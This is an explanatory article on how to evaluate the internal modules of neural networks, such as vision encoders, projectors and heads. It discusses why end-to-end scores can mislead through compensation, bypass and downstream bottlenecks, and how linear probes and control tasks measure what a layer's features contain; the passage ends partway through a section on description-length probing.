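# How to evaluate the internal modules of a neural network

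## What are the modules of a neural network, and what does end-to-end accuracy measure?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that are learned from examples. The function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. A module is a part of this chain with a definite input and output. It can be as small as one layer or as large as a whole language model with hundreds of billions of weights. Developers usually judge a network by its end-to-end accuracy, which is the score of its final output on a test set of examples kept out of training. Evaluating the internal modules means finding out how well each one does its own work, and end-to-end accuracy is only indirect evidence of that.

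A textbook chapter, *Feedforward Neural Networks*, writes a network of n layers as fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). For whole modules three letters are enough:

y = h(g(f(x)))

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The backbone f is the large module that turns x into features, the numbers that one module passes to the next. A feature map is a set of features arranged by position in an image. The connector g converts the features into a form that the last module, the head h, can use, and h turns them into the answer y.

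### Three example networks

An image classifier is the simplest case. The backbone produces a feature map, g averages it over all positions (this is "pooling"), and h, a small layer, gives each class a score. Where to divide the network is partly a matter of convenience. *Feature Map Convergence Evaluation for Functional Module* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the same kind of classifier into just two modules, D(x) = F(C(x)), where C is the backbone and F is the pooling and final layer together, but the computation is identical.

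*Unveiling the Black Box* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides BEVFormer, a camera-based detector for driving, into three modules. The first extracts features from the images of six cameras around the car. The second combines these features into one grid that maps the ground as seen from above (the bird's-eye view). The third, the detection head, predicts the position, orientation, speed and category of each obstacle.

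A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer in text. Its vision encoder f cuts the image into patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. In the small cybersecurity model *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), the encoder turns an image of 384 by 384 pixels into 729 vectors of 1,152 numbers each. The projector g then converts each vector into one of 2,048 numbers, the size the language model h uses for pieces of text. The language model processes these image vectors exactly as it does text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the much larger Qwen2.5-VL as working in the same way.

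| Network | f | g | h | Usual final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | backbone | pooling | classification head | share of correct labels |
| Driving detector | image features | bird's-eye-view features | detection head | mAP and NDS |
| Vision-language model | vision encoder | projector | language model | share of correct answers |

A head is usually small, but the vision-language model is an extreme exception. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a projector of 50 million weights that joins an encoder of 400 million to a language model of 743 billion. In papers on such models, "backbone" often means the language model, but below it always means the module that turns raw input into features.

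### How the modules train

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the output for an example is from the right answer. The forward pass runs the input through f, g and h to produce the output. The backward pass uses backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. It works back from the loss through h, then g, then f. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

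An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 updates, as in the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. Developers of very large models tend to count tokens, the pieces of text or image that the model processes, rather than epochs. A loss curve is a plot of the loss against epochs or updates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

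Freezing a module means keeping its weights fixed while other parts train. Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further for a particular purpose. It can change all the weights or, as Google notes, only some of them, typically those nearest the output.

The savings from freezing a module depend on its position in the network. The backward pass can stop at the earliest module that is still training, so if the encoder f is frozen, its intermediate values don't need to be stored. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* reports that freezing the encoder halved the memory used for these values. Freezing the language model h does not give the same saving when the projector g before it is still training, because the derivatives must pass through h to reach g.

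### What the final score measures

For a classifier, accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the total number of predictions, so 40 correct out of 50 is 80%. Detectors need a more elaborate measure because a predicted box can be nearly right. On nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, the usual scores are mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes detection score (NDS). mAP counts a detection as correct when its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground plane. NDS combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and other attributes.

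All of these are properties of the whole composition h(g(f(x))) on a particular test set. Replacing the head changes the accuracy even though the backbone f stays the same.

Accuracy does not fully describe even a network's output. *Feedforward Neural Networks* gives the example of a small network that reads handwritten digits. After five epochs it labelled 97.0% of the test images correctly. Fifteen epochs later it labelled 97.7% correctly, but its loss on the same images was much worse. Accuracy measures only how often the most probable label is right, whereas this loss also penalises confidence in wrong labels. The loss can therefore get worse while accuracy rises slightly, if the network becomes far more confident in its remaining mistakes. Whether the network has improved depends on what its user needs.

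### Why the inner modules have no right answer

In end-to-end training, only the output y has a target. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the paper that made backpropagation widely known, wrote that the hidden units, those between input and output, have "actual or desired states [that] are not specified by the task". The error they minimize is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, taken over the output units only.

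The chain rule shows what this means for a backbone. Write a = f(x) for its features, b = g(a) for the connector's output, and L for the loss. For a weight w inside f,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂b · ∂b/∂a · ∂a/∂w

Only the first factor depends on the right answer, while the next two depend on the current head and connector. Training therefore moves the backbone's weights towards whatever helps the current g and h, and never compares a with a correct version of a.

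Useful features can still arise. One of the 1986 networks learned facts about two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Its input had a separate unit for each of the 24 people but did not indicate their nationality or generation. After training, one unit in the next layer mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also correctly completed the four facts that Rumelhart and colleagues had left out of training.

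But other features would have worked equally well. If f ends with a linear layer and g begins with one, as the projector in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* does, we can multiply the features by any invertible matrix A and the first weights of g by the inverse of A. Every feature may then have a different value, but the output is the same for every input, and so are the loss and the accuracy. A test that compared the features number by number with a reference copy would pass one backbone and fail the other, though the two are equally good.

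A backbone can be good in more than one way, but some features are still worse than others. If the backbone f gives identical features to two images that need different answers, no choice of the later modules g and h can get both right.

The missing target matters more when many layers lie between the loss and the backbone. *BEVFormer v2* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) made this case for driving detectors. The usual loss applies to predictions from the bird's-eye-view features, so it reaches the image features only through the projection from ground to image, and only at the image positions that the relevant grid cells sample. *BEVFormer v2* added a second detection head, with its own loss, directly on the image features. With a ResNet-50 backbone (a standard image network), the ordinary detector scored 37.9, 40.0 and 41.0 NDS after 24, 48 and 72 epochs. With the extra head, the scores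 were 41.4, 42.8 and 42.8, so the detector scored higher after 24 epochs with the extra head than after 72 without it.

A better backbone may not explain all of this gain, because the extra head also gave the final head first guesses about where objects are. Yang and colleagues tested this with a control, on the larger ResNet-101, in which the first guesses came from a second head on the bird's-eye-view features. The control scored 42.8, against 42.6 for the ordinary detector and 45.1 for the version with a direct loss on the image features, so a second stage alone helped very little. Guesses made from the camera's viewpoint may still be better than those made from the bird's-eye view, and the final score doesn't show whether the gain came from that or from an improvement in f.

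### Who needs to know the state of a module

Someone who reuses a backbone receives a checkpoint of f and attaches a new g and h. Most builders of vision-language models start from an existing encoder, according to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026). *VectraYX-Vision-1B* uses SigLIP, a general-purpose image encoder, on screenshots of program code and network traffic, and keeps it frozen by default. SigLIP's scores on its original task were measured with different modules after it and on different images.

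A poor NDS doesn't identify which module is at fault. The detector may have weak image features, a bad transfer to the ground grid or a badly trained head, and each needs a different repair. For this reason, the Tsinghua University group that produced both papers by Zhang and colleagues argues that modules should also be evaluated individually. The group calls the property to be measured training maturity, which is roughly how far a module has come towards giving later modules what they need. A later module can also compensate for a weakness in an earlier one, which can hide the fault altogether.

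The third case is deciding which modules to train further, where practitioners mostly follow recipes. The common recipe for vision-language models trains the new projector first, with the encoder and language model frozen, and then trains all three together. *VideoChat3* (2026) explains that a randomly initialised projector could otherwise destabilise the trained modules on either side of it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training the projector alone on 67 billion tokens before training all three modules jointly. *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) adds a stage between these two, in which the projector and language model train while the encoder stays frozen, and claims that training fails to converge without this three-step order. That claim is too strong, since Qwen3-VL and *VideoChat3* both go directly from training the projector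 to training all three modules.

End scores are not much help in choosing. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares further training of Qwen3-VL-8B with the vision encoder frozen and with it open, as an average over six benchmarks:

| Training schedule | Encoder frozen | Encoder open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | 68.63 | 68.42 |
| Merged | 66.88 | 67.74 |

Freezing scores 0.21 points higher under one schedule and 0.86 points lower under the other. These differences are small, and their sign depends on the choice of schedule, which has nothing to do with the encoder's condition. A developer could not infer from them whether more training would improve the encoder.

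### Information, use and room for improvement

"Is this module any good?" runs together three questions that need different experiments.

One question is what information a suitable reader could extract from the module's features, whether or not the network contains such a reader. The answer depends only on f(x), so we can ask this even about a backbone that has no head.

The rest of the network may not use that information. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) examined the vectors that represent the image within the language model's own layers. For 33.3% of the Art Style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, they found that these vectors contained the correct information but the answer did not reflect it. Better image features would not help with such questions. Following the same logic, *Read Before You Use* (2026) freezes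 the encoder and the projector and trains only the language model, to improve how it handles the visual evidence it already receives.

Lee and Han (2026) point out in *SACQ* that compressing one layer of a robot-control network can change that layer's own output very little and still have a large effect on the robot's final action. The networks they compress have a vision encoder, a projector, a language model and an action head, and compression means storing the weights with fewer bits. To measure each layer's effect, they run the complete network with one layer at a time at lower precision and record how much the action changes.

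Room for improvement is the hardest of the three to determine, because it depends on the kind of training and on which other modules may change too. The ordinary driving detector gained 3.1 points from more of the same training, between epochs 24 and 72, but a different loss function helped more and sooner. Further training can also make a module's features worse. LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, starts from SigLIP and continues to train it together with the language model. Liu and colleagues compared the features that reach the language model with those of the original SigLIP on six visual tasks, and the original was better on all six. For example, it scored 41.6 against 36.9 on matching corresponding points between two pictures. They took the newer features after the projector, so part of the decline may have occurred in g rather than in f.

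## Can the final score be good when a module is poor, or poor when a module is good?

Both happen, and researchers have produced each in experiments. The score can be high with a poor module if a later module makes up for it (compensation), or if the network can pass the test without that module's work (bypass). The score can be low with a good module if a later one fails to use its features (a downstream bottleneck). Sometimes the later module would learn to use them with more training, so the good features raise the score only after a delay.

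### Compensation by a later module

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) damaged the vision encoders of several vision-language models and tested how far the language model could compensate. The largest, LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023), joins an image encoder called CLIP to a language model with 13 billion weights. Each of CLIP's 24 layers uses self-attention, which lets the vector for one image patch take in information from the other patches. The task was to identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, at the patches that cover them. A patch of plain fur could come from almost anywhere on a cat, so its vector needs information from the rest of the picture.

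The score comes from the logit lens, a technique that converts a vector inside a language model directly into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary. For each part it is

1 − log(rank of the correct word) / log(size of the vocabulary)

at whichever patch gives the best rank. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.9 puts the correct word in about third place. The undamaged 13B model averaged between 0.82 and 0.92 on each of seven classes, over 2,840 part regions in 567 images.

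Takishita and colleagues then blocked self-attention between the patches of the part and the rest of the image. Blocking it in the language model alone lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that CLIP had already given the patches most of the context they needed. Blocking it in both modules lowered the scores sharply. When it was blocked in CLIP alone, the scores stayed much closer to those of the undamaged model, because the language model used its own self-attention to rebuild much of the missing context without further training. As the damage to CLIP grew, the language model needed more layers to do this, so the jump in the score came later.

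The language model could compensate only up to a point. When the experimenters blocked only CLIP's last six layers, the 13B model's scores were nearly normal. Blocking the last 18 was about as bad as blocking all 24, so leaving the first six intact made almost no difference. Takishita and colleagues infer that the language model cannot replace the work of the first six layers, but their comparison seems to point to the middle 12 layers.

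The size of the language model mattered too. BakLLaVA, which joins the same kind of CLIP encoder to a language model with 7 billion weights, still had a considerable gap with six layers blocked. So the same encoder fault can be detectable with a weaker language model but not with a stronger one. Takishita and colleagues did not measure how many questions the damaged models answered correctly, so this is evidence only about a ranking inside the network. Blocked attention is also a cruder fault than too little training.

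### Passing the test without the module

A robot policy is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained one that received only the images. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, against 47.8% for the same design with instructions. All of the network's language processing therefore added 3.2 percentage points on this test.

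The reason lies in how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so a scene with a cabinet nearly always goes with "open the cabinet". Lian and colleagues express this with an inequality from information theory. For an instruction ℓ, an action a and a visual scene v,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much information the instruction and the action share, given the scene. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once we know the scene. If the scene determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and a policy can fit the data perfectly without using the instruction.

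A second benchmark, LIBERO, separates the two situations. In three of its four subsets, each scene has one task. In the fourth, Goal, several tasks share the same arrangement of objects, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or putting it on the stove.

| LIBERO subset | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
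| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Lian and colleagues conclude that standard policies often ignore language. Their table is evidence against a strong reading of this, because a policy that ignored its instructions could not have reached 97.4% on Goal. The policy without instructions was trained separately, so its results are evidence about the tests rather than about standard policies. They show that a policy could score high on Spatial, Object or Long even if its language module did nothing useful.

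A milder bypass occurs in vision-language models. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When they deleted a random 75% of the image vectors before these reached the language model, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models scored slightly higher with a quarter of the vectors deleted than with all of them present.

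The paper gives this result under the heading "Vision is not Needed", which goes too far. With no image at all, seven models scored between 0.50 and 0.57 on POPE, where guessing gives 0.50. They needed the image, but could mostly do without its detail. Caution is also needed because, as Lan and colleagues point out, self-attention in the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining vectors may carry some of what the deleted ones held.

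They therefore also altered the pictures. With three quarters of the image area blacked out, the seven models still scored 0.76 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 on intact pictures. In another test, they took questions whose correct answer was yes and hid only the object asked about. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes 99% of the time with the original pictures, 94% with the object's exact shape blacked out, and 84% with a black box over the whole area. The box is the better test because a black silhouette can still reveal what the object is. When an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, the model still answered yes 34% of the time.

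These changes did lower the probability that the models gave to "yes", often without changing the answer. Accuracy on POPE would therefore fall only slowly as an encoder lost fine detail, because the general character of a scene is often enough to guess what is in it.

### Good features that later modules do not use

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision encoders both alone and inside complete vision-language models. Each encoder had the same weights in both tests because it stayed frozen while the projector was trained.

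One task, low-level matching, shows how the comparison works. The first picture has one marked point, and the second shows the same scene in different light or from a different viewpoint, with four lettered points. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues took its feature vector at each point and chose the letter whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the first, which means that it pointed most nearly in the same direction. This needs no training. The complete model received the same pictures with a written question and had to answer with a letter. In a third condition it received a blank image. The results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, were:

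| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 0.536 | 0.225 | 0.298 |
| Low-level matching | 0.819 | 0.170 | 0.251 |
| Which object is closer | 0.887 | 0.653 | 0.597 |
| Matching parts by function | 0.411 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Art style | 0.675 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
| Odd object out | 0.598 | 0.315 | 0.311 |

For low-level matching, the features supported 82% accuracy, but the complete model did worse than guessing. Its answers came largely from a preference for particular letters, which it also showed when given a blank image.

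When tested alone, DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders on five of the six tasks, but it did not give the best complete model on any task. Most of the complete models scored nearly the same when given blank images, so their order probably has little to do with vision, although Fu and colleagues present DINOv2's drop as a change in ranking. Using these final scores to choose an encoder would be almost the same as choosing at random.

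Three further experiments located the problem. The same direct comparison still worked on the image vectors after the projector and through most of the language model's layers, so the information had not been lost on the way. Training a few extra prompt vectors on 1,000 examples of each task helped only a little. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, and on most tasks tuning the language model gave the largest gain. For low-level matching, they also compared how often the model chose each letter with how often that letter was correct. The mismatch, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.494 before fine-tuning, 0.500 after tuning only the encoder, 0.364 after tuning only the projector and 0.121 after tuning only the language model.

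The complete model's test is harder, however, because the model has to find the lettered dots in the picture, while the direct comparison gets their positions from the experimenter. Tuning the language model increased its attention to the dots' positions, so part of the gap probably came from failing to find them. The language model also stayed frozen during the image training in the main experiments, which makes its poor use of images less surprising. But Fu and colleagues saw the same pattern in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model.

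Newer models do better, and their remaining failures are more specific. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the part-matching test and separated points with a common name, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points without one, such as the joint between two frame tubes. They also let the models reason in writing before answering.

| Model and kind of point | Best written answers | Direct comparison of features |
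|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, named | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, unnamed | 42.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, named | 65.3% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unnamed | 47.9% | 61.6% |

The figures in the last column are slightly inflated, since they come from whichever layer of the language model gave the best result. Even so, the larger model's features were hardly better than the smaller one's, while its answers were 6 to 8 points better. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the larger model had better vision.

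The contrast was sharper with artificial shapes. Qwen3-VL-8B matched stars, circles and other familiar shapes almost perfectly, but it matched random squiggles only 57.1% of the time, although its features were good enough for 86.1% accuracy. Shahgir and colleagues narrowed the gap by teaching the models made-up names for the squiggles, and narrowed it further by training them on the matching task. So the architecture could use these features, but ordinary training had not taught the models to do so.

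Other work places the loss at the same point. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) shows that vision-language models are bad at judging how steeply a textured surface slopes. Yet a linear probe (a small model trained on frozen features) recovered the slope from every layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's vision encoder, accounting for more than 99% of the variation. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised the accuracy of models from four families without any training, by masking images to highlight the regions that the models' deeper layers already attended to. The original accuracy had therefore understated what the existing modules could do.

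A score may also be low because the task does not involve the module at all. *A failure of Imagination* tests whether vision training helps a language model with problems that a person would solve by picturing them. The models had to count rectangles and trapeziums, either in a picture or in the shuffled lines of code that draw it. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral did well with the picture but far worse with the code, where they did no better than the corresponding language models without vision training.

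This problem differs from the one Fu and colleagues found, because here later layers had no good visual features to use. The vision encoder never runs when the input is code, and probes found no more visual structure in the text features of vision-trained models than in those of the other models. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce, from the code, the internal vectors that the original produced from the picture. The copy counted better from code, even with more shapes than it had seen in this training, although it was never given the counting task or its answers. The low score on code was therefore not evidence of a poor vision encoder, and the encoder's output was good enough to train from.

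### Features that become useful later

*The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) studied a very small network, with about 78,000 weights, that processes a sequence one item at a time and stores information in a matrix. The sequences contained key-value pairs among a lot of noise. When a key appeared again as a query, the network had to give the value paired with it. In each training run, accuracy either stayed near chance, at about 3%, or rose abruptly to above 90%.

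Aquino-Michaels fitted a linear model to decode the stored values from the memory matrix in 13 ordinary runs that failed, with accuracies of 3% to 14%. On new sequences, this decoder got 52.3% of the associations right. The same procedure with the wrong key got 5.2%, so the decoder was not just guessing common values. About half of the required information was in memory, even though the network's answers were close to chance.

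Improving the memory alone did not help. One variant of the network stored items so that the matrix's effective rank, roughly the number of directions it uses substantially, stayed at 9.9 instead of 2.6. The variant solved the task in 2 of 16 runs, compared with 3 of 16 for the ordinary network. The training schedule mattered much more. When the size of the updates shrank more slowly, 11 of the same 16 runs had succeeded after 2,000 updates, and 13 after 4,000. Many of the earlier failures at 2,000 updates were therefore due to the schedule.

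The failed runs are only partly an example of a good module with a bad score, because their memories were unfinished. The decoder recovered 88.4% of the associations in the ordinary runs that succeeded, more than in the failed runs. Those successful networks answered 93.3% of queries correctly, so the decoder misses some of what the memory holds. Aquino-Michaels decoded the failed runs as they stood at the end and did not follow the same memories through to success. It is unknown whether larger networks behave this way.

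At a single checkpoint, delay looks the same as a downstream bottleneck, because in both cases the information is present but the output is poor. Only further training can distinguish them, and the result may depend on the kind of training, as it did for the squiggles.

### Why the output does not determine the features

An invertible matrix can change the features between two linear layers without changing the output, provided that the second layer undoes it. For a linear backbone W₁, a linear head W₂ and any invertible matrix R,

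W₂W₁ = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)

so the backbone RW₁ and the head W₂R⁻¹ together make an equivalent network.

Let R = diag(100, 1), which multiplies the first feature by 100 and leaves the second unchanged. In the table, semicolons separate matrix rows.

| | Original network | Network changed by R |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | [1 2; 3 1] | [100 200; 3 1] |
| Features for the input (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (300, 4) |
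| Head | [1 1; 2 −1] | [0.01 1; 0.02 −1] |
| Output | (7, 2) | (7, 2) |

Both pairs of matrices multiply to [4 3; −1 3], so the outputs agree for every other input too. No test of the output can distinguish the two networks, but many measurements of the features can. The length of the feature vector grows from 5 to about 300. If the two features originally vary independently and by the same amount, their effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.06, by the formula Lan and colleagues use.

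Cosine similarity changes as well. The feature vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) have a similarity of −0.28, but after the change they are (300, 4) and (300, −4), with a similarity of 0.9996. So if a direct comparison like the one Fu and colleagues made succeeds, the information must be there, but if it fails, the features may only be badly scaled for it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) similarly warns that a result near chance from its probes of 14 frozen encoders means that those probes recovered little, and that the information may still be present.

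The two networks also respond differently to further training. Under plain gradient descent, the derivative for the first row of the changed backbone is 100 times smaller than in the original, while the weights in that row are 100 times larger. One update therefore changes the row by a proportion 10,000 times smaller. The reverse holds for the first column of the head, which changes by a proportion 10,000 times larger. The networks' outputs match exactly now but would generally differ after one more update, so networks with the same score can differ in how much room they have to improve.

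Most networks put a nonlinear function between their linear layers, which removes much of this freedom. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a feature by 100 before ReLU has the same effect as doing so afterwards, so diag(100, 1) still works. Reordering the features also works if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. But mixing features generally fails. For example, suppose the original network has the values (1, −1) before ReLU, and R replaces the first feature with the sum of both. The original network passes on (1, 0). The changed network computes (0, −1), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the 1.

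With ReLU, the exchanges that work for any weights are permutations and positive rescalings. That still allows a great many equivalent networks, since a layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways and each unit can be rescaled by any positive factor.

The same notation describes the experiments in a simplified form. A head compensates for a backbone distorted by R by applying R⁻¹, which is impossible if R has no inverse. For example, diag(0, 1) erases the first feature, and no choice of W₂ can recover it. If the first column of W₂ is zero, the head never uses the first feature, so the quality of the first row of W₁ doesn't affect the output. The score is then high on a test that needs only the second feature (a bypass) and low on a test that needs the first (a downstream bottleneck).

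### Does this matter if the network is deployed whole?

A developer who ships a complete network might answer that only the final score counts, because users receive the outputs and never use the features on their own. The algebra supports this view. The original network and the one changed by R give every user the same result, so there would be no reason to prefer one for its tidier features.

The argument holds when the weights are final, the modules will stay together, the test inputs resemble those that users will supply, and the only decision is whether to release the network. Even heavy compensation is then harmless, because the system works as long as the language model reliably restores what the encoder leaves out.

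Better tests of the whole network's final outputs were enough to expose the bypass. The success rate of the robot policy without instructions fell to 9.8% on LIBERO Goal. On SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the training data, it succeeded in almost no trials, while the ordinary policy of the same design succeeded in 55.2%. An internal check is more useful when nobody can list the inputs in advance, because it may reveal a dependence that the available tests don't cover.

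The argument fails once someone reuses or replaces a module. A 13-billion-weight language model may compensate for an encoder's faults, but the same encoder may perform noticeably worse with a smaller language model. Even replacing one good module with another can hurt performance, because later modules adapt to the particular features they receive. If we attach the original backbone from the example to the changed head, the output for (1, 1) is (4.03, −3.94) instead of (7, 2), although both backbones carry the same information.

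It also fails when the developer has to decide what to train next. A score of 0.170 on low-level matching could lead the developer to replace the vision encoder, even though DINOv2 was the best of the four encoders at that task and the language model was the part that needed training. In the memory experiment, someone who judged the ordinary network after 2,000 updates on the original schedule would have abandoned 13 of 16 runs. Eight of those 13 succeeded from the same starting point when the updates shrank more slowly.

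## What does a small classifier trained on a layer's features reveal?

The same output can come from different internal features, so testing a module separately requires examining the features themselves. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from one layer's features. A high score shows that a small classifier can extract this information from the layer. However, the network's later layers may not use the information, and part of the score may come from what the probe itself learned.

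### How probing works

The usual form of the method comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the network.
2. Run labelled examples through it and record the features of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those features.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples kept out of its training.
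5. Repeat with a new classifier at every layer, and plot accuracy or error against depth.

For the features hₖ of layer k, the probe computes

p = softmax(W hₖ + b)

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only W and b, to raise the probability of the correct label. For a linear classifier this problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima where training could get stuck. The labels can be the network's own classes or any other property that someone has annotated.

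Early layers can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for a practical probe. Alain and Bengio averaged each feature over all image positions in one network and kept 1,000 random features per layer in another. These shortcuts can lower a layer's score for reasons unrelated to its training. In the second network, keeping 1,000 features lost much less from a layer with 4,000 than from one with 426,320.

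### How the score changes with depth

ResNet-50 is an image classifier with 16 main blocks. Alain and Bengio probed a copy that was already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Place in ResNet-50 | Probe error |
|---|---|
| Input image | 99% |
| Block 1 | 94% |
| Block 3 | 88% |
| Block 7 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 51% |
| Block 16 | 31% |

The error falls almost steadily with depth, except for a small rise at block 8, where the feature map shrinks from 28 by 28 positions to 14 by 14. Inception v3, another image classifier, showed the same gradual improvement after two weeks of training. The loss is computed only from the network's output, so the steady improvement across earlier layers is a by-product of training.

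A 94% error at block 1 is therefore normal and doesn't indicate a badly trained block. It makes more sense to compare a layer with the same layer in another checkpoint than with deeper layers of the same network.

Probes can also expose a dead module. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately oversized 128-layer network to classify handwritten digits, with a skip connection that carried the input past the first half. The network trained successfully, but even after 2,000 updates the probes detected no useful signal in the first half, although its weights were not zero. The falling loss did not reveal this bypass problem, which the previous section described.

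A layer can get a good probe score without having learned anything. In a small, untrained digit classifier with random weights, the probe's error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a deeper layer. Random layers can make classes easier to separate, so evaluators should compare a layer's probe score with that of the same layer in an untrained network.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

Because a probe is itself trained, with enough capacity and data it could learn the task from almost any features that preserve the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word has.

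For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a verb and "the" always a number. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
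|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the meaningless one. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably help.

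Subtracting a probe's accuracy on control labels from its accuracy on real labels can reverse the ranking of two layers. Suppose a probe on layer 4 scores 95% on real labels and 88% on control labels, while a probe on layer 9 scores 92% and 60%. Layer 4 has the higher accuracy on real labels, but its selectivity is 95 − 88 = 7 points, compared with 92 − 60 = 32 points for layer 9. Memorising could explain most of the probe's success at layer 4 but much less of it at layer 9.

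A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

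Selectivity is easy to overinterpret. A score of 7 does not mean that the features contributed only 7 points, because a probe that could memorise may not have done so on the real task. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), makes the opposite mistake of treating high selectivity as a sign that the features genuinely encode the property. The control score depends on the features as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a prompt-based probe, which reached 74.48% on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

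Recent studies design the control to test for the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. All 50 probes beat this control, and the average margin for LLaMA 3.1 8B was 0.284 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

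Another useful baseline is a classifier that uses only surface features of the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) and *Excess Separability* (2026) both use one alongside randomised labels, and *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires some of its probes to beat a classifier based on word frequencies by at least 10 points.

### Measuring how easily a probe learns

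Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the effort needed to reach a given accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the features but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block without any model, at log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain after each block, and the total is the online code length:

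L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their features)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

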